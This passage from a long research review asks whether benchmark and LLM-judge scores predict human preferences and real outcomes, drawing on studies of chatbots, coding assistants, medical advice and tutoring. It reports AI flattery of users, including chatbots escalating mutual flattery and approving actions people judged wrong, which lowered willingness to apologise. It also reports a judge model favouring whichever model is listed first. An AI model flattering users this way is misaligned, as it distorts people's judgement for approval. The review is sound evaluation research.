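The score and the human ratings put the models in the same order in 21 of the 28 pairs and in the opposite order in 6. People rated the two models equally in the remaining pair, which gives a tau-b of 0.546. All 6 reversed pairs include Kimi or Gemini. A buyer who chooses by the score from all eight models gets the one people liked most. But a company that needs to download a model and run it on its own computers can choose only between Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, and by the score it would pick the one people liked less.

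Noise could explain the reversals. The rises differ by only 0.08 between the best and worst models, while the 95% interval for each model's rise extends about 0.1 either way. People's average ratings are also close, from 3.67 to 3.84. The intervals for tau-b and rho both include zero, so the study doesn't establish that the score ranks models better than chance. The score put people's favourite model first, but that isn't strong evidence because a random score would do so one time in eight.

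There may also be a real difference between the two measures. The reviewers' ratings exceeded the automated grades most on dashboards, charts, chatbots and mobile pages. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.4-Mini is less sensitive than people to visual coherence and polish, which they notice at once. If so, the score would underrate models whose reports lead to better-looking sites.

### Real people and the models that played them

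The support company could also try to replace its twenty participants with simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this idea by running one experiment with real people and again with a language model playing each of them. The participants had taken part in an earlier project in 2023, when they rated chatbot replies and described their values and what they wanted from AI. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

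- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- a pooled model, which is the standard model after further training on the preferences of all the earlier project's participants;
- a personalised model, which had similar training but also learned settings for each participant;
- a prompted model, which is a Llama model that received a written description of the participant before the conversation.

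Each participant did four rounds: one on any subject, one on something important to them, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw replies from four models side by side and chose the best. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models had anonymous labels and random positions on the screen.

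People chose the personalised model's opening reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the standard model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. Their ratings after the full conversation followed the same order, with the personalised model 5.8 points above the standard model, the pooled model 4.3 points above it and the prompted model 3.6 points below it.

For the simulation, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them. The table compares GPT-4o's rankings with people's rankings in 1,855 rounds. A model's strength is a number fitted to all the rankings together, and is higher for models that tend to rank near the top.

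| Source of the ranking | Correlation of model strengths with people's | Average tau with the person's own ranking | How often it has the person's favourite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own 0–100 ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people are with themselves, which is a realistic ceiling for any simulation.

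The version with a correlation of 0.99 in the first column wrongly ranked the pooled model first, while the version with 0.98 ranked all four models correctly. Pearson's r is high whenever the two popular models score well above the two unpopular ones, whatever the order of the top two. The mistake would have mattered little here, because people rated the personalised model only 1.5 points above the pooled one and their rankings didn't clearly separate the two.

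GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. A tau of 0.22 means it put 61% of a person's pairs of models in the right order, and a tau of 0.11 means 56%. Random guessing would get 50%, and people's own ratings got about 79%. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 32.3% of the time. People ranked the personalised model first in roughly a third of rounds, so always naming that model would have worked about as well. The profile and the conversations therefore seem to have given GPT-4o almost no help in picking a favourite.

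Part of the reason is that GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first in its instructions. After its own conversations, it ranked that model best 44.9% of the time and the model listed last 7.2% of the time, while people had only a slight preference for the model on the far right of the screen. The researchers had randomised the order, so the bias helped every model equally and largely cancelled out in the totals, but it made individual rankings less reliable. A company that always listed its current chatbot first would give it a large, undeserved advantage.

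The simulated users also favoured safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. An LLM judge rated how much users flattered the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 10. Simulated users averaged 3.4 and real users averaged 1.2.

Overall, the chatbots flattered simulated users more than real ones. But when a real user became more flattering, the chatbot's next reply tended to become more flattering too, whereas it became less flattering when a simulated user did so. A test with these simulated users could therefore miss a chatbot that gets drawn into increasing mutual flattery with real users. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues call their method relatively naive, so newer simulators may be more realistic.

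### What the ratings rewarded

Both models with further training on people's preferences were more popular than the standard one. To look for the reasons, Kirk and colleagues had an LLM judge score all the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. On average, the two models with further training scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for flattery, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity (giving concrete advice instead of platitudes).

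The trained models also wrote longer first replies, averaging about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 262 for the prompted one. People tended to choose longer replies: for every 100 characters more, the odds that they picked a reply were 1.57 times as high. After adjustment for length, the personalised model still had a significant lead over the standard one, but the pooled model lost much of its lead. The prompted model's deficit in choices and rankings was no longer significant, so its main fault may have been short replies.

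Specific advice seems to have mattered more to people's ratings than flattery. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, compared with 2.3 for flattery and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much higher the trained models scored on each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for flattery and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These estimates are rough and based on associations, but they suggest that people liked the trained models partly for their more specific advice, which is a good reason, and partly for their flattery, which is a doubtful one.

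A benchmark that penalized flattery would probably rank the trained models below the standard one, even though people rated them higher. Choosing between the benchmark and the ratings requires knowing how flattery affects people, which a rating at the end of a conversation can't measure.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

In *PRISM-X*, people stated their preferences by rating models, ranking them and saying how much they would pay for them. These measures usually agreed. For example, the model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72.3% of the time. The researchers also recorded which model people wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The top model by these behavioural measures matched the top model by stated preference only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks from four models.

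People wrote more to the personalised model than to the standard one, and more often turned to it first. They rated the pooled model clearly higher than the standard one and the prompted model clearly lower, but neither difference showed up in how much they wrote or which model they turned to first.

The experiment may understate how informative behaviour can be, because participants had to talk to all four models and had no reason to come back to one the next day. But a score can't agree with both stated preferences and behaviour if the two disagree, so a claim that a score "matches human preferences" is incomplete without the name of the measure.

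### Differences between people

A single ranking can also hide differences between people. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and everybody's votes go into one ranking. For 115 active users, the correlation between a user's own ranking and the combined one averages 0.43 with Elo ratings. With Bradley–Terry coefficients, which estimate every model's strength from all of a user's votes at once, the average is 0.04, and 57% of users have a correlation near zero or negative.

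Thin data could explain much of this. Suppose all users had identical tastes, and each cast 50 votes on 20 models. Each model would appear in only five of a user's votes, so its win rate would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, one user's win rates would correlate with the true ones at only

10 / √(10² + 22.4²) ≈ 0.41

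That is close to the Elo figure, even with no difference in taste. Bradley–Terry coefficients are even more unstable with so few votes, because a model that lost all of its two or three contests can get an extremely low strength. The same users' votes give 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by the other, so differences in taste can't fully explain the lower figure.

A better test would split each user's votes into two random halves and rank the models by each half. If two halves from the same user agree no more than halves from two different users, the votes show no sign of personal taste. Some of the variation between users' rankings is probably real, since users' topics and writing styles help predict their rankings.

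*PRISM-X* suggests that personal taste matters, but not much. Adapting the model to each person raised ratings only 1.5 points above those of a model trained on everyone's preferences. This may understate the effect of personal taste, because that model could already have learned what people who ask certain kinds of question tend to like. A single ranking is probably good enough for the support company unless its customers fall into very different groups. In that case, it should compare the models separately for each group.

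### Judges that change with the language

LLM judges also grade inconsistently across languages, which is a problem for a company with customers in several countries. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six judges grade the same AI-written software on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's grades averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English, on a 100-point scale, but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. In seven of the 15 pairs of judges, the judge that gave higher average grades in one language gave lower ones in another.

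These reversals show which judge gives higher grades, not which is more accurate. They also don't show that the graded systems would rank differently, since a judge that lowers every system's grade equally leaves their order unchanged. But comparing grades across languages is risky. If the company used a single pass mark, it might approve a chatbot in English and reject it in Spanish even when its replies are equally good in both.

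Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human ratings. For each judge and language, they calculate

judge's average in that language − judge's average over all languages − all judges' average in that language + overall average

The result measures how unusually generous the judge is in that language, and the researchers subtract it from the judge's grades. They tested the method on 700 pairs of answers in seven languages, with a known human preference for each pair, and averaged the verdicts of five judges. The averaged verdicts agreed with people on 68.7% of the pairs before the correction and 76.6% after.

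That gain is hard to explain. Each judge's generosity is measured relative to the other judges, so the corrections within any one language add up to zero. Subtracting them should leave the average of the five judges unchanged, unless the corrected panel combines the judges in some other way. Ties may explain the gain, because the researchers count a tie as a disagreement and rounding errors in the correction could break an exact tie in either direction. The result is therefore weak evidence that the correction brings judges closer to people. The method also can't detect a fault that all the judges share, such as grading every Swahili answer too low.

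### Liking a model and benefiting from it

The human measures in these studies all record people's reactions to an output or a conversation, usually within minutes. In *PRISM-X*, people who asked for help with stress rated the advice before they could follow it. The design experts in *UXBENCH* judged whether a repaired booking page seemed easier to use, but nobody counted how many customers completed a booking. Schaeffer and colleagues had annotators judge long conversations that other people had held, so an annotator could find career advice convincing without knowing whether it suited the person who asked for it.

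The support company's own study would have the same gap if its participants only rated replies. To find out whether the chatbot people like best also solves the most problems, the company has to give people problems to solve and check the results.

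## Experiments in which people do tasks with the models

Researchers use two designs to measure how well people do tasks with AI, judging by correct answers, time taken or work completed. In a **ranking experiment**, different people work with different models, and their results give a human ranking to compare with the automated one. In a **with-or-without experiment**, people work either with AI or without it. Only a ranking experiment can directly test whether a score puts models in the right order. If a company finds that a chatbot raises the share of customers who solve their problem from 60% to 70%, it still doesn't know whether a lower-scoring chatbot would have raised it to 75%.

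Ranking experiments need many participants because whether someone solves a problem depends heavily on the person and the problem. Suppose two chatbots have true resolution rates of 60% and 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,470 customers per chatbot. If the rates were 60% and 85%, it would need only about 46 per chatbot. Its planned study of twenty people is too small to detect either difference reliably. Most published experiments compare only a few models.

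### Search engines, topic models and early language models

The search engine study by Hersh and colleagues ranked only two systems, a standard formula for ordering search results and the best-scoring alternative the researchers found. The alternative scored 81% higher on a set of old topics. The researchers then had 24 librarians and graduate students search for six new topics each, three with each formula. Participants found 39% of the instances of a topic with the better-scoring formula and 33% with the standard one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the formula's advantage had not carried over to real users.

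That conclusion is too strong for the data. When Hersh and colleagues repeated the automated test on the new topics, the formula's lead shrank from 81% to 17.6%. Its lead when people used it was 18.2%, almost exactly what the score would predict, but 24 searchers were too few to rule out chance. The match may also be chance, since the searchers' whole difference came from one topic, the countries that import Cuban sugar.

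Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, proposed that the benefit was missing because people can find useful documents even if a system puts them further down the list. If so, a score that rewards the exact order of results would exaggerate how much a better system helps.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues found a clearer reversal with topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They showed people the main words of a theme with one outsider mixed in, such as "butter" among words about football. If the theme makes sense, the outsider is easy to spot. Models that assigned a higher probability to unseen text often produced themes in which people were less likely to spot the outsider.

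Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of test to language models with HALIE, a framework for evaluating people and models together. They compared four models on five types of task, and the model that did best alone was not always the best to work with. The exam task used only 30 questions, too few to show firmly which model helped people most.

### Programmers with seven models

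Most experiments on AI and programming have compared people working with and without AI, or have studied a single tool. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 earlier studies that each tested one model, and it tests seven. Its 243 participants, mostly computer science students, each worked with one model or none and had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Three of the models suggested code as people typed, and the other four answered questions in a chat window.

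The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model. People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Rank on benchmarks | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 1 | −60 seconds | – | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3 | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
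| CodeLlama-7b | 4 | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |

Benchmark scores and time saved rank four of the six pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau 0.33). A random ranking would agree at least this well 9 times in 24. But both reversed pairs involve GPT-4o, which the researchers added later, without random assignment, and tested only as a chatbot. It saved 18 and 4 seconds less than the other models in those pairs, differences well within the noise. The remaining three models are in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in six.

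Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed how many tasks people finished. People completed 3.6 tasks on average, so there was little room for a difference. The study is therefore weak evidence about exactly how the models rank in helpfulness, though it suggests that the weakest model helped least.

Mozannar and colleagues also found that productivity did not rise in proportion to benchmark scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the 7b version, and people completed tasks 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it (95% interval from −11.2% to 24.6%). The second speedup may have been as large as the first, but a proportional one would have been more than four times as large, far above the top of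 the interval.

One reason is that a better model speeds up only part of the work. If someone spends 100 of 400 seconds reading the task and testing the code, an instant, perfect model can make them at most four times as fast. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates a similar limit for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. If people review every output, review time alone would limit the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times.

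The benchmark may also have tested the wrong kind of work. Some of the study's tasks were algorithmic problems taken from HumanEval itself. Compared with people without a model, people with one were 11.4% slower on the algorithmic tasks, but 26.3% faster at rearranging data and 17.1% faster at editing existing code. These figures are only suggestive, but a company whose programmers mostly edit code should test models on editing.

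CodeLlama-34b ranked last in programmers' preferences, although they worked faster with it than with the 7b version. They accepted fewer of its suggestions, copied from its chat replies slightly less often and rated it least helpful. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the 7b version or GPT-3.5, and many people complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code. These faults may have annoyed programmers more than they slowed their work.

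This reversal shows that the choice of human measure can change the ranking. It is only one pair, though, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models wasn't significant, so it doesn't prove that preferences are generally misleading. How long accepted code stays in the program may be a better guide to productivity than how often people accept it. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the program more often over the next minute than those from the 7b model, in line with the time people saved.

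A newer ranking experiment used a much longer task but only two models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So the difference between good models can still matter a great deal on long tasks. But the experiment is a weak test of automated scores, because a random score would rank two models correctly half the time.

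### Exam questions answered in conversation

A benchmark gives the model the complete question, but a person may shorten it, leave out a number or ask about something else first. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how much this matters by turning 396 MMLU questions into conversations. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The main study and two pilots produced 7,336 conversations in total.

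GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama on average when people used the models, but its lead shrank. When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. When people used them, its lead was 9 points if they could turn to the model at once and 5 points if they had to try the question themselves first. A buyer who expected a 25-point benefit from GPT-4o would therefore have gotten much less, and Llama might be the better purchase if it were much cheaper.

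The ranking of person, model and pair was less stable. In mathematics, GPT-4o alone did best, people alone did worst, and people using GPT-4o came in between. Llama was much weaker than GPT-4o, but people using Llama did no worse than Llama alone. They were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. People using GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%.

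AI help still benefited people overall. Among people who answered first alone and then with a model, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, someone who gets 50 of 100 questions right alone would keep 45 of those right answers and correct 27 of the 50 wrong ones, scoring 72%. Anyone who scores below about 84% alone would benefit at the same rates, though the rates probably vary with the person and the model.

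Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the person asked nearly the original question and submitted the model's answer. If the models had differed only in those conversations, a 25-point gap would have shrunk to 8.5 points, close to the observed gap of 9 points. This calculation is crude, since the models surely differed in other conversations too, but it shows how easily a large gap can shrink.

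Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that a model always answered correctly alone but that people got wrong with its help. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So people had usually never received a correct answer, rather than receiving one and rejecting it. In most of these conversations, the person's opening question differed from the original, often by leaving out necessary information.

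The format of the automated test also affected how closely its scores matched people's results. Many MMLU leaderboards require a single letter with no explanation, which prevents a model from working through a problem as it would for a user. Accuracy in that format differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points.

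Simulated users did not automatically improve the prediction. The researchers compared accuracy on each question they had kept out of the simulator's training.

| Automated method | Correlation with people using GPT-4o | Correlation with people using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
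| Simulated user trained on the study's conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without extra training, the simulated user predicted which questions were hard less well than asking the model directly did, because it rarely made the mistakes people make. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 points for Llama, although for Llama this put it only slightly ahead of the model's own free-text answers. The test conversations involved the same two models and the same subjects as the training data, so a company couldn't assume the simulator would work for later models or for its own customers. The correlations also measure only how well a method predicts which questions are hard, and a method could be mediocre at that yet still rank models correctly.

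### Medical advice and the information lost on the way

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, preprint April 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026) combined both designs. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to name medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except in the control group, where people used whatever they normally would at home. Most of them searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

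| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | In conversation: mentions one | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | Alone: right course of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. People chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time with any of the models, which was not significantly different from the control group. GPT-4o alone was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing a course of action, but people who had it as an assistant did not do detectably better than people who searched for themselves.

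The ranking also depends on which stage the researchers measure. Llama 3 was best at naming relevant conditions on its own, Command R+ was most likely to mention one in conversation, and people's final answers included more relevant conditions with GPT-4o than with the other two models. The rankings by conversation and by final answers are exact opposites, but two random rankings of three models would be opposite one time in six, and several of the differences are small, so this isn't evidence of a real reversal. Still, a chatbot that lists many possibilities is more likely to mention the right one but also gives the person more to choose from. An LLM judge that only checked whether the right condition appeared in the transcript would miss that problem.

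Bean and colleagues found that information was missing on both sides of the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts they read, the person's first message described only part of the scenario. In seven of those 16, the person added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. These omissions help explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario.

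People then left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One person trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

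The models made errors too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another person received part of an American phone number and advice to call the Australian emergency line.

Across scenarios, the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using the models. The researchers selected 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In some cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions about a scenario's conditions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer for that scenario.

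Simulated patients also did better than real people, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, real people using the same model typically did only 2 to 3 points better. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's.

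As in *ChatBench*, these comparisons concern which scenarios people find hard, not how the models rank, and three models would be too few to test a ranking. Simulated patients might still rank models correctly, as simulated users in *PRISM-X* roughly did for preferences. The trial's more important lesson for a buyer is that a model can score 95% on its own while people using it do no better than they would with a search engine.

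The models in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher medical scores will lead to better results for users. A practical test for the support company would let participants describe a problem in their own words and then check what they do at the end. Tickets written by an expert would hide the details that users leave out, and graded transcripts would not show whether users act on the advice.

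### When time, effort and opinion disagree

Experiments that compare work done with and without AI can't rank models, but they can show how much two human measures of the same work differ. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They chose their own AI tools, so the trial compares a mixture of tools with none.

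Developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A survey of these developers would therefore have suggested that AI saved them time, when their recorded working times showed the opposite. Those times were also self-reported, but separately for each task.

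Such an error in people's opinions makes a ranking wrong only if it differs between tools, as is true of an LLM judge's errors. A company that compares chatbots by asking users "How much time did this save you?" assumes that the error is the same for each chatbot, but the low ratings for CodeLlama-34b suggest that it can differ.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on everyday tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Its three studies had 2,691 participants. In the second, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and another group did them. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, which wasn't statistically significant. On the easier versions of the tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI. Writing or pasting the prompt took an average of 48.7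 seconds, and better answers from the model wouldn't reduce that time.

But AI did reduce mental effort, although by less than expected. People who had to use it rated their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people working alone. For a customer who mainly wants to save effort, the chatbot that takes slightly longer may be the better choice.

The result for effort was the reverse in the first study, where people could choose whether to use AI. Those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). People also used AI more often on the harder tasks, which may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in the second study by assigning AI at random. The same problem could affect a company that compares customers who chose its chatbot with those who called a human agent.

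Random assignment can still give biased results if people avoid the experiment. METR began a second developer trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

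METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose AI halves the time for four tasks in ten and makes no difference to the rest. If developers hold back those four, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI.

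Giving everyone the same task, as METR later did in its comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, prevents participants from choosing tasks that favour one condition. The comparison is also more useful to a buyer, because nobody has to work without AI. However, using a single task makes the experiment less realistic, because one task can't represent a job.

Opinions were again much more favourable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers believed AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial. The survey and the trials covered different people and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't directly measure how much people exaggerated.

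AI can also speed up a task by more than it raises the value of a person's work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes AI's benefit on the tasks people used to do, its benefit on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten is ten times as fast at that task, but the value of their work rises much less if the chart is too minor for them to have ever spent ten hours on it.

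The benefit may also be smaller for the company as a whole. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. With agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent a larger share of it back for revision. The model that helps a programmer write the most code could therefore rank lower when judged by how much software the company finishes.

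Errors can change a ranking in the same way. Lijo argues that anyone measuring the time AI saves should also count the extra errors that get past the people checking its work. Suppose the support company's human agents use AI to draft replies. With one model, they save 120 minutes per 100 replies compared with working alone, but miss five extra errors. With another, they save 80 minutes and miss one extra error. The first model saves 40 more minutes but results in four more errors, so it is the better choice only if an error takes less than 10 minutes to fix. If each error leads to a 30-minute phone call, the first model loses 30 minutes overall and the second saves 50.

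## Experiments on what people learn, believe and do afterwards

The chatbot that helps students most while they revise may not help them most in an exam they sit without it.

### Practice marks and exam marks

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of the four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without laptops or books. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

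The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions containing the solutions, students' common mistakes, and a direction to give hints rather than answers.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the full results. The table shows them as marks out of 100, calculated by adding each tutor's estimated effect to the average mark without AI.

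| Condition | Practice mark | Rank in practice | Exam mark | Rank in exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 1 | 31.7 | 2 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 2 | 26.7 | 3 |
| No AI | 28.4 | 3 | 32.1 | 1 |

Two of the three pairs are reversed, so Kendall's tau is −0.33. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a random order of three conditions has at least two reversals half the time. One reversal is also a statistical tie on the exam, where GPT Tutor and no AI differ by only 0.4 marks. In the other, more important reversal, GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17% compared with no AI, and both differences are statistically significant.

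Practice marks ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the exam did, so a school that had already decided to buy one of the two would have chosen the better one by using them. But a school using them to decide whether to buy GPT Base at all would have expected a large benefit and got worse exam results.

Automated scores would have been even less useful. Both tutors run on GPT-4, so a benchmark of that model gives them the same score. Counting correct answers would favour GPT Base, the wrong tutor. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. GPT Tutor would score close to zero on that test because it is designed to withhold answers.

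GPT Base's mistakes seem to explain little of the harm. It raised practice marks by an estimated 36 points on problems where it never made an error, and lowered them by about 9 on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. On the matching exam problems, the estimated losses were 3.5 and 6.4 points respectively, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Arithmetic errors may have done more harm, but the evidence for that is weak. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate model would have raised practice marks a great deal without preventing the loss of learning.

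The students' own assessments didn't reveal the problem. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

The exam in this experiment came straight after practice, so it can't show what students remembered later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without, then tested them immediately and again after a week. Those who had used AI did better on the first unaided test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students presumably chose how to use it, so the more diligent ones may have chosen tutoring.

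Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, found a similar split within one product. They gave students learning mathematical proof a chatbot for questions and a separate tool that reviewed their proofs. Access to the product improved homework. Chatbot use was often associated with lower midterm scores, while use of the review tool was often associated with higher final exam scores. These exam findings are correlations, and less confident students tended to use both tools more.

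A later measurement can also show a benefit that an immediate one does not. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms. Students working with LearnLM, Google's model for education, and students working with human tutors were about equally good at correcting their misconceptions, but the LearnLM students did better on the topics that came next.

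It's also unclear whether a model with better benchmark scores teaches people more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, although GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The studies differ in many other ways, which could hide a real difference. Still, this result gives buyers no reason to assume that a few extra benchmark points will help students.

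Tutoring companies also shouldn't treat speed as success. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of records from the online maths platform ALEKS. College students' time on word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, fell by 26.9% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. A company that tracked only completion times would have seen this as an improvement, but the researchers link it to weaker knowledge, using problems that are harder to hand to AI as a comparison. This evidence is less secure than evidence from random assignment.

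### Flattery and willingness to apologise

In PRISM-X, people preferred the models that flattered them more. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how that kind of agreement affects people's judgement. They first calculated an automated score for 11 models, defined as the share of approving replies among those that clearly approve or disapprove of what the user did.

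Across 3,027 requests for advice, humans approved of the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They approved of 47% of the actions in a set of statements about lying, breaking the law and other harmful behaviour.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

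| Measure | Difference with the approving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |
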